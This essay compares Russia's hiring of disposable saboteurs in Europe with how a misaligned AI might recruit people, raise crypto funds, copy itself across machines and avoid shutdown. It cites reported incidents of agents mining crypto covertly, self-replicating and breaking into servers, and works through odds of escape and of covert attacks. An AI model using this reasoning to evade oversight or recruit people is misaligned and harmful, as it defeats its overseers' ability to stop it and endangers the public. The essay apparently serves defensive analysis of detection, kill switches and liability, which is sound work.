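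Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba discovered an AI agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency without permission during training. The case is evidence that an AI might seek funds without being asked to. It is also mildly reassuring, because the people running the agent noticed.

Defenders can make it harder for an AI to get money that no one is monitoring. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strong identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms. An AI would have to deal with such companies to earn money and to buy computing power. The checks are less useful once the AI has cryptocurrency, because anyone with the key to a wallet can spend from it without proving who they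 are. The AI could pay a recruit who accepts cryptocurrency without either of them passing a check.

### Finding a target

Russian handlers vary in how much they know about their targets. The one who wanted the Riga office attacked sent photographs of the building and a video apparently filmed on an earlier visit, but he first called it a political party's office and only later named the Ukrainian organisation. According to Lrytas' *Perspėja* (2026), another recruiter told a supposed agent in Poland to gather information on Ukrainian organisations and aid collection points himself, and to wait for approval of a target. A state might have been expected to do that research rather than leave it to an untrained recruit.

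An AI could do that research at least as well. In AISI's July test, the Mythos 5 agent looked up two software maintainers before writing to them. Secret intelligence would matter more for a guarded military site or a person in hiding, and an AI would usually have no access to it.

An AI working inside a company might know that company better than a foreign spy does, because it may be able to read internal messages and staff lists and see how the computer systems are laid out. A misaligned AI that wanted to avoid shutdown would probably be more interested in its own developer than in a target like the warehouse in Leyton. Defenders cannot withdraw information that is already public, but a company can limit what its AI agents read and log what they look up.

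Recruits who scout a target in person create another chance to stop the plot. The group whose contact allegedly wanted a nuclear scientist killed reached the gate of the Weizmann Institute, where a guard stopped them, and better online research wouldn't have got them inside.

### Ordinary goods and special devices

Most of the jobs in Vot Tak's report need only things a recruit can buy in a shop, so the state supplies no materials. An AI would be at no disadvantage in this respect.

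The incendiary parcels, by contrast, travelled between the Baltic states and Poland for almost a month, according to VSquare, one of the outlets that reconstructed their route. Each person who stores or moves a special device might talk.

Even Russia's network seems to use strangers to look for parts. One contact wanted a supposed recruit in the Czech Republic to buy and deliver detonators. An AI could make the same request, but the recruit, the seller or a parcel company might report it, and the AI would have no officer nearby who could supply a replacement.

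Bombs may be the wrong comparison for an AI that wants power rather than destruction. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control from public information, describes a power-seeking agent that accumulates computing, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure. Companies sell most of these openly. A person who rents a server room for an AI needs a contract and proof of identity. For that kind of task, materials would hardly be an obstacle, and the recruit would mainly provide a legal identity.

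*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that an AI might hijack robots and so need people less. That would change which materials it needed, but the robots' owners could still notice that they had lost control of them.

### What an arrest costs the sponsor

A handler in Russia loses little when police arrest a recruit, and an AI might not care about the arrest either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Krook adds that the law does not treat an AI as a person capable of guilt. He would hold users and hired workers responsible, and developers too in some cases. This could help indirectly by giving people who might be punished for an agent's actions a reason to watch it.

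However, defenders don't have to deter an AI if they can disable it. A phone like Earl's could lead police to the company that ran the model, and the company could stop the agent the same day without a trial. So an AI may be indifferent to what happens to a recruit and still need him to avoid arrest.

*Governing AI Agents* warns that switching off an agent may be costly when a business depends on it, or impractical if the agent can resist. A company might hesitate to switch off an agent that manages its warehouses if the only evidence came from one suspect's phone. The delay could give the agent time to finish another task, so companies would do well to decide in advance what evidence is enough to justify a shutdown.

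Spare copies of an AI would protect it only if no single company or account could stop them all. Qu and colleagues consider a case where all of an agent's copies draw on a single wallet that its developer set up, and note that the developer could hinder them all by withdrawing the funds.

### Computers that somebody owns

Q, the handler of the Vilnius arsonist, was apparently safe in Krasnodar because the Russian government did not want to hand him over. An AI has to run on computers that somebody owns.

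Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. A level 1 agent depends on a human sponsor for its accounts and computers, while a level 2 agent covers its own costs. A level 3 agent can also restart itself on other machines, and a level 4 agent can change its own code and methods when defenders adapt. They point out that shutting down the host can stop a level 2 agent however much money it has. An AI could therefore have ample money for recruiting people and still have no haven from shutdown.

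At level 3, the agent survives only if it starts new copies faster than defenders remove them, which the paper writes as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. Suppose each copy starts another every seven days on average. If defenders remove a copy after five days on average, the copies will die out. If defenders take ten days, the number of copies tends to grow. Even then, an AI that began with a single copy would die out about 70% of the time (7 divided by 10), because defenders might catch the first few copies before they had multiplied.

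That calculation assumes defenders find each copy independently. In practice, finding one would probably help them find the others, so the odds would be worse for the AI. But the example also shows that a few days' delay in detection can turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

### Stolen and foreign hardware

One reply is that an AI could make its own haven by running on stolen computers or in countries that are slow to cooperate. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a May 2026 test by Palisade Research in which models told to copy themselves did so across deliberately vulnerable machines. It also reports that outside experts thought such large transfers would attract attention on a monitored network. The Decoder reports that in one run an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Shutting down all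 four would mean dealing with four legal systems.

As with the gang leaders who moved abroad, this would probably delay defenders more than stop them. A government that found an AI useful might protect it, but the AI would then depend on that government and might have to obey it.

An AI would protect itself better by hiding than by crossing borders. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that an AI spread across many home computers could be "effectively impossible" to track down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses a remedy from Vermeer (2025), an AI that hunts other AIs, but it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Replacing the affected networks and computers would give much greater confidence that the AI was gone, but the paper describes this as unlikely unless the damage had come close to threatening human existence.

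A widely scattered AI would be safer than Q in one respect, since Polish investigators think they know where he lives. But the most powerful models would be the hardest to hide this way, at least until strong models need less computing power, because they require specialised hardware that ordinary homes don't have. A smaller model could run in more places and might be good enough to handle recruits, since Privet Bot's messages were short and simple, but it would have more trouble breaking into new machines as defenders removed it from old ones.

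Real break-ins by AIs have so far been brief. On 11 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut them out two days later, before it knew whose models they were. Defenders can therefore evict an AI without identifying it. But an AI might not need to hold a machine for long to direct one crude fire, since the Leyton warehouse burned four days after Earl received his first task. It would need much longer for an operation like the parcels.

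Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI has already broken into and out of systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical in October. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not make them highly robust. It expected the deployments' robustness to increase substantially within months.

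Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies are combining ways to detect suspicious agents, stop them and cut off the resources they need, because strong AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That ability would help most with an AI that still runs on its developer's machines, and much less with a copy already running elsewhere.

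### When failure is useful

Even a failed attack spreads fear, which Russia can use politically. According to Detector Media, Indrek Kannik, who directs Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security, says the fear is meant to bring to power politicians who would withhold support from Ukraine. The commentary in Euractiv describes vandalism that Russia designs to spread on social media.

Even a video can be useful to a state when few other sponsors could use it. On 15 May the recruiter in Vot Tak's Lithuanian test offered $500 for video proof that Ukraine was launching drones from Lithuania. Four days later, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukraine was planning drone attacks from the Baltic states. The timing could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the recruiter's bosses knew what their government was about to say.

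For an AI that needed a task done in secret, a failed attempt could be worse than no attempt. If success is worth 1 to the AI and failure exposes it, causing a loss of L, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than L / (1 + L). If the loss equals the gain, the AI needs a chance of success above 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it needs a chance above 90%.

Only about 11% of Islamic State's remotely directed plots succeeded. At that rate, an attempt would be worthwhile for an AI only if the harm to it from exposure were less than about an eighth of the gain from success. Those plots were attempts to kill people, and a recruit is much more likely to succeed at renting a server. The low success rate therefore gives an AI more reason to avoid hiring strangers for violence than for errands.

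An AI would still gamble in some situations, partly because some failures expose nobody. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next week would have little to lose from exposure, and might take risks that an AI that expected to stay in use would not. An AI that wanted to spread fear, perhaps because a terrorist had instructed it to, could also gain from failed attacks for as long as it kept running.

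### More conversations with few willing people

The recruiter who claimed to earn $15,000 a month complained that he spent 18 hours a day at the computer. He said he received 100 to 150 messages a day, or one every seven to eleven minutes of that time. An AI could answer that many in seconds and hold thousands of conversations at once. It could also do the work of several layers of a network, with no separate coordinator or paymaster to pay or trust. Whether this would lead to more fires depends on what currently limits the handlers.

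Recruitment adverts are plentiful. Vot Tak counted more than 20 million disguised job posts on Telegram in the first half of 2026, though Ukraine's military intelligence has reportedly given the same figure for Discord, and one figure may be a garbled version of the other. By 1 June, Ukrainian courts had issued 47 convictions that year for sabotage or terrorist acts. In 33 of them the defendants had been recruited through Telegram, which is about one conviction for every 600,000 posts.

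Convictions understate the handlers' success, because trials take time and police don't solve every case. Ukraine recorded about 800 crimes committed on Russia's behalf in 2025. At that pace, there would have been about 400 in the first half of 2026, or one for every 50,000 posts. Neither figure is a success rate per person, since the same people must have seen the same adverts many times. Where recruiters have already filled the job chats with adverts, another 20 million posts would probably reach few new people. An AI would add more by answering everyone who replies, or by searching places that the recruiters have neglected.

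Russia could also handle more replies by hiring more recruiters. The ability to run many conversations is therefore more useful to a lone criminal or an AI acting for itself, neither of which has paid staff.

Another problem for such a sponsor is that some of the people it contacts will report it. Suppose each person has a chance q of doing the job and a chance r of making a report that ends the operation. If the AI approaches people one after another, the chance that somebody does the job before anybody ends the operation is q / (q + r). If one person in a thousand would do the job and one in a hundred would make such a report, that chance is about 9%. Contacting people faster doesn't change this figure, because the report also comes sooner.

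An AI that approached everyone at once could do better if defenders were slow to act, since a recruit might finish the job before anyone had read the first report. It could also do better if it lost only one account per report. Both conditions depend on how defenders respond to reports, so quick action by platforms and hosting companies is especially valuable against an AI. For Russia, r is close to zero, because its recruiters keep working from inside Russia even though people report them constantly. Mass recruitment is therefore most useful to a sponsor that already has a safe haven.

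Large campaigns are also easy to notice. On 12 May alone, about 10,000 nearly identical posts on Telegram named the same contact. Vot Tak's reporters had been watching the network for more than six months and could talk to its recruiters by answering the adverts. Police can do the same, much as the FBI did with Islamic State.

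## What the record of arrests predicts

If a single seized phone could expose an AI, its risk would depend on how often and how soon police catch its recruits. The fullest European figures come from ICCT and Globsec, which published a first count in September 2025 and an update in February 2026. The researchers include only cases they can confidently attribute to Russia, so they leave out many others.

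### What researchers have counted

The first edition, ICCT's *Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, listed 110 incidents and 131 people, and the update listed 151 incidents and 172 people. Of the 41 additional incidents, one dated from 2023, 20 from 2024, eight from early 2025, and only 12 from the second half of 2025 or early 2026. These dates don't support theSUGGESTION in The Insider's *Number of Russia-linked hybrid attacks in Europe has increased sharply since mid-2025* that the additions were a sign the campaign had accelerated since the autumn. The first edition had missed at least 29 of the 139 incidents in its own period, or about a fifth. Many cases become public only when an investigation ends, so the update has presumably missed recent ones too.

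About 95% of the 172 people had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Only one case involved operatives of the Russian services, and nine more involved people with some connection to them. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports a count by the risk firm Dragonfly in which Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024. Both figures describe the people on the ground. The 172 do not include an officer who picked the target from Moscow, so although the 95% is good evidence about who takes the risks, it is poor evidence about how much of the work a state does.

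Estimates of motive vary more. ICCT found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in 26 of the 172 (15%), whereas the Polish officer who spoke to Yaffa for The New Yorker thought pro-Russian feeling was the main motive for two of 62 suspects (3%). ICCT's category is looser, since most of its "believers" also took money and it includes Dylan Earl's group, although the judge thought greed was Earl's main motive. The Polish figure is probably the better guide to why recruits act.

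Newer counts differ on the trend. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) found that sabotage linked to Russian intelligence rose 16% in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Dragonfly reports a 62% increase in "hybrid attacks", a vaguer term. Small Wars Journal (2025) cites an analyst who found only four cases of Russian sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025, while IISS recorded 55 incidents of hybrid activity between November 2024 and March 2025. Differences this large must come mainly from what each researcher counts.

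The mix of incidents in the IISS data is more informative than the total. Arson attacks rose from seven to 14, and incidents with explosive devices rose from four to 11. Arson's share of all recorded incidents rose from 7% to 16%, which implies that the total fell from about 100 to about 90. So more incidents could have killed someone, even though there were probably fewer incidents overall.

### How soon police make arrests, and whom they reach

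None of these datasets gives the time between an attack and an arrest, and individual cases vary widely. Romanian authorities detained Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa before he started a fire. British police arrested Earl three weeks after the Leyton fire. In autumn 2023, a group in Latvia burned the premises of a company involved in a defence project. The authorities detained three suspects about a year and a half later, in spring 2025, when the fourth was already in prison for an unrelated crime.

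Some suspects get away. The main suspects in the November 2025 explosion on a Polish railway line left for Belarus immediately, and Poland could only obtain Interpol notices for them, Notes from Poland reports. An average time to arrest would leave these men out and make the police look faster than they are. About half of the people in ICCT's data did not live in the country they attacked, and ICCT thinks that people who travel in for a job are harder to catch.

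Police seldom arrest the handlers. Serbia arrested 11 people over a series of provocations in France and Germany, but a twelfth suspect, who had reportedly trained them, is still at large. Investigators can sometimes at least name a coordinator, as in Poland, which has charged a Russian man with coordinating at least 30 operatives for the FSB. *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) similarly says that European services disrupt individual plots but find the networks harder to stop.

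Police have had more success against organisers outside Russia. After an arson attack on a Starlink ground station near Warsaw, The Insider reported on 13 October 2026 that Germany had detained two suspects. By 4 November, Turkey had detained 85 members of a gang linked to the fire, and German police had arrested a Turkish man suspected of organising it. Not all 85 were necessarily involved, but police had caught a suspected organiser within a few weeks, which they have hardly ever managed when the handler was in Russia. An AI on a company's servers would be in a position more like the Turkish gang's than that of a handler in Russia.

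### What the record leaves out

Of the first 110 incidents, 89 were "successful" and 21 were foiled, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*. That is a success rate of 81%. But Novinite reports that European security services claim to have prevented more attacks than succeeded, which would put the rate below 50%. Both claims could be honest. Services keep many foiled plots secret, and the first edition warned that the number of disrupted plots could be significantly higher, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Hybrid War on Europe Runs on Criminals*.

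Other events are missing from the count as well, and they do not all bias the rate in the same direction.

| Event | Likely to be in the count? | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Police stop a plot and keep it secret | No | Success rate looks too high |
| A recruit takes the money or the plane ticket and disappears | Hardly ever | Success rate looks too high |
| A fire passes for an accident or an ordinary crime | No | Success rate looks too low |
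| A recruit photographs a site and nobody notices | Hardly ever | Success rate looks too low |

Many cases could be missing. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Some of the 320 surely had nothing to do with Russia, but the authorities rarely identify the perpetrators, so they can't tell which.

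"Success" also covers different things. ICCT's incidents include stickers near Paris and skeletons left at the Brandenburg Gate as well as arson and bombs. Almost anyone can put up a sticker, so an average over the whole list overstates how reliably recruits carry out difficult jobs. A completed attack also may not achieve what the sponsor wanted. IISS concludes that the sabotage has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and that European defence spending rose by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025.

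The same bias may affect ICCT's finding that roughly 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person. Suppose that 100 recruits work alone and another 300 work in groups of three. Police have a 20% chance of identifying each person, and identifying one member exposes the whole group. They would then find 20 of the lone recruits and about 146 of those in groups. Of the recruits they found, 88% would have worked in groups, compared with 75% of all recruits. ICCT is probably right that most recruits work with others, but lone recruits are likely to be more common than the data suggest. An AI would also do best to look for lone recruits, because they have no accomplices who could expose them.

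### Are the recruits really disposable?

Kevin Riehle, the expert witness at Earl's trial, argues in The Moscow Times against the phrase "disposable agent", saying it draws attention to the recruits who get caught and away from those who remain undetected and are moving on to harder tasks. He writes that Soviet services hoped every low-level agent would develop, and that an arrest wasted their effort and alerted the other side to their methods. One of his examples is Masaji Shii, a Japanese prisoner of war whom the Soviets recruited and sent home. The US Army's Counter Intelligence Corps later hired Shii as a linguist, and he did the corps considerable damage.

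Some recent evidence supports Riehle. One of the men who blew up the Polish railway line reportedly had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed attack on a factory in Ukraine. IISS describes a group of "semi-skilled" proxies, between the mass of untrained recruits and the professional officers, and says more of them are using complex methods such as home-made bombs. We would expect this if some recruits survived their first jobs and learned from them, although Russia could also have got more capable people by hiring gangs.

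The main reply is that a sponsor can hope to promote a recruit and still not mind much about losing him, so "disposable" may be a fair description of how it treats losses even if it badly describes what the sponsor hopes for. Soviet officers put time into ideological training for the prisoners they sent home, whereas most of the people who now travel to another country for a job get a few hundred euros. Wagner used Earl more than once, as Riehle points out, but Privet Bot went on advertising after Earl's arrest.

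Riehle's argument may apply better to a misaligned AI than to Russia. An AI that could not risk an arrest would have good reason to find a few reliable people, keep them for a long time and give them tasks that attracted no attention. If it succeeded, very few of its recruits would appear in a dataset like ICCT's.

### Two sums with opposite answers

The same recruits can look hopeless or quite adequate, depending on what the sponsor wants. If a plan requires all n tasks to succeed, and each has an independent probability p of success, the plan works with probability pⁿ. If the sponsor needs only one success in n such attempts, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

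| Chance of success per task | All five tasks succeed | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (Islamic State's remotely directed plots) | 0.002% | 69% |
| 20% (an invented figure) | 0.03% | 89% |
| 50% (the ceiling implied by the services' claim) | 3% | 99.9% |
| 81% (89 of 110) | 35% | Almost 100% |

The right-hand column applies to harassment, since Russia can be satisfied if one warehouse in ten burns, and it doesn't much matter which. The middle column applies to an AI that needs one person to rent a room, another to install the computers, and others to keep them running and paid for. Even if each recruit succeeds four times in five, a plan like that would fail about two times in three, because every recruit has to succeed.

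An AI with a simple aim, such as getting one person to open one account, could also fall in the right-hand column. And states sometimes run operations with many steps. The organisers of the Vilnius parcels needed a chain of couriers, but they posted four parcels, and three caught fire.

None of the percentages is a true success rate. The 81% comes from a list that groups incidents involving stickers with those involving bombs and omits an unknown number of failures. The services' claim is a boast that outsiders cannot check. The 11% comes from terrorist plots, so it is weak evidence about paid errands.

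The assumption of independence matters at least as much. An AI that could repeat each failed task once, without the first failure exposing it, would raise its chance of completing all five from 35% to 83%, using the 81% figure for each task. For repeated attempts, assuming independence may instead overstate an AI's chance of success, because all the attempts may depend on the same company's servers. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and each failure has a 50% chance of getting the AI shut down, the chance of at least one success in ten falls from 89% to about 33%. The simple formula for repeated attempts fits Russia's handlers fairly well because they have a safe haven, and it would fit an AI only if the AI had one too.

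### Crimes that need a foreign power

Arrests also depend on whether the recruit has broken a law, and some laws that police now use against recruits would not cover work for an AI acting for itself. In Britain, the sabotage offence in the National Security Act 2023 applies only to someone who intends to benefit a foreign power, or who acts for one and knows or reasonably ought to know it, and a misaligned AI is not a foreign power.

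Arson would be prosecuted in much the same way if the recruiter were an AI instead of a state. Mensah, Rose and Asmena went to prison for arson, and prosecutors did not have to show that they knew about Russia. The difference would matter more for a recruit's first tasks. Polish authorities arrested five people accused of photographing infrastructure, hanging posters and painting graffiti for Russian intelligence between March 2024 and February 2025. Someone who did the same in Britain for an AI might have committed no crime except the graffiti.

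Early intervention would also be harder because conspiracy in English law requires an agreement with another person, and a recruit who had dealt only with an AI would not have made one. Police could still charge him with an attempt once he had gone beyond preparation, or with possessing petrol he meant to use on someone's property. If he had brought a friend into the plan, both could be guilty of conspiracy. Most known recruits work with others, so this gap is probably narrow in practice.

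Ashton Evans's conviction for not reporting the Mayfair plot relied on terrorism law, which leaves another gap. English law has no general duty to report a crime, and an act counts as terrorism only if it serves a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. An AI planning to have a building burned to avoid being shut down might have no such cause. A person who heard about the plan and kept quiet might then have committed no offence.

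An AI that posed as Wagner would leave its recruits more exposed to prosecution, because someone who burned a warehouse intending to help Russia could meet the foreign-power test even if no Russian had ever written to him.

### Who answers for an AI's crime

Krook argues that crimes organised by an AI would often leave nobody to punish. He considers five scenarios: an AI that breaks the law on its own initiative, a user who wants a crime, an unidentified user, a group of users, and a chain of several agents. In each, he asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker would be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. That party is clearly liable in one outcome, liable depending on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and not liable in the other nine.

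The tally overstates the problem because it counts parties rather than crimes. The AI can't be liable in any of the five scenarios, which accounts for five of the tally's nine. The worker could be liable in all five if he knew enough. So the real gap appears when the worker didn't know what he was doing and no user intended the crime.

Krook imagines a terrorist whose AI agent hires separate people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage and get tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and the workers don't know what it is for. English law would treat them as innocent agents and the terrorist as the perpetrator. If a misaligned AI directed them instead, responsibility would pass from the workers to software, which no court can convict.

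How often this happened would depend on how many workers were truly ignorant. Krook thinks a worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may be guilty through wilful ignorance. The Israeli court took a similar view of Elimelech Stern. Jencius would be a harder case under English law, since he says he suspected he was smuggling drugs. An accomplice must know the essential facts of the crime, and a man who thinks he is smuggling drugs does not know he is helping to burn an aircraft. He could still be guilty of a crime, but probably a much less serious one.

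Krook's account of liability needs two corrections. First, a user's foresight that a crime was possible is now only evidence of intent. Krook suggests that a user who asks for one crime is responsible for a bigger one of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that test, from the 1985 case *Chan Wing-siu*, in *R v Jogee* in 2016. A user whose AI went too far would therefore be harder to convict than Krook implies. Second, the Serious Crime Act 2007 made it an offence to assist a crime knowingly even if nobody goes on to commit it, whereas Krook writes that people who help escape liability in that case. A worker who knowingly rented a getaway van could be guilty even if the robbery was called off.

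The case closest to a real test is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told a Replika AI companion that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that it was impressed, and later told him that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook writes that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for the crime, and that a human who had said the same would probably have been an accessory. The judge did not focus on the company's liability. However, Chail had raised the plan himself, so the chatbot encouraged him but did not recruit him.

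Developers could be liable for negligence, but only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. As incidents accumulate, it should become harder for them to claim that a harm was unforeseeable. After AISI's report on Mythos 5, a developer could hardly argue that nobody expected an agent to deceive strangers. Krook would go further and hold developers strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, for AI agents that create serious risks to society as a whole.

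He would also apply strict liability to users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge. This seems a mistake for workers. A courier who realises too late what he has delivered can be a very useful witness, but he is less likely to call the police if he is guilty regardless of what he knew. A law that protected workers who reported promptly would probably expose more AI agents than one that punished them for being fooled.

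Prosecutors may still be tempted to charge the worker. Krook points out that when the user is unknown, the worker is the only human anyone can identify, and that the police would have a strong incentive to find some way of holding him responsible. The arrest figures for crimes organised by AI could then resemble the Russian ones, with many people arrested from the bottom of the chain and hardly anyone from the top.

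### What early attempts would probably look like

Suppose a misaligned AI tried to hire people for arson or break-ins while still running on computers that its developer or a hosting company controlled. If its recruits behaved like those in the earlier cases, most attempts would probably be small, and police could trace many of them to an account that a company could examine and close. Such a case would do limited harm and give a clear warning of what the AI was trying to do.

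Somebody would have to recognise the warning, though, and at Leyton nobody did until after a second fire in Madrid. Police who have spent years on Russian cases may assume that an unknown username on a recruit's phone belongs to a Russian, especially if the AI claimed to be one. They could guard against this by routinely asking who paid for the account and what software ran it.

If a state gave its handlers AI to write their messages, outsiders could learn very little about the change from the arrests. Recruits would still go to prison while their handlers stayed in Russia or Iran. The number of cases might rise, but it could also rise because investigators had finished more old cases, as it did between ICCT's two editions.

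The record is least useful for predicting tasks that look lawful. A person who rents a server room for a client he has never met, or signs for a delivery of computers, has in many cases committed no offence, and there is no fire or victim to alert the police. An AI that kept to such tasks might produce no arrests, so the absence of arrests would not be evidence that it wasn't hiring people. The hosting companies, banks and hiring sites that dealt with its workers would be much more likely than the police to notice.
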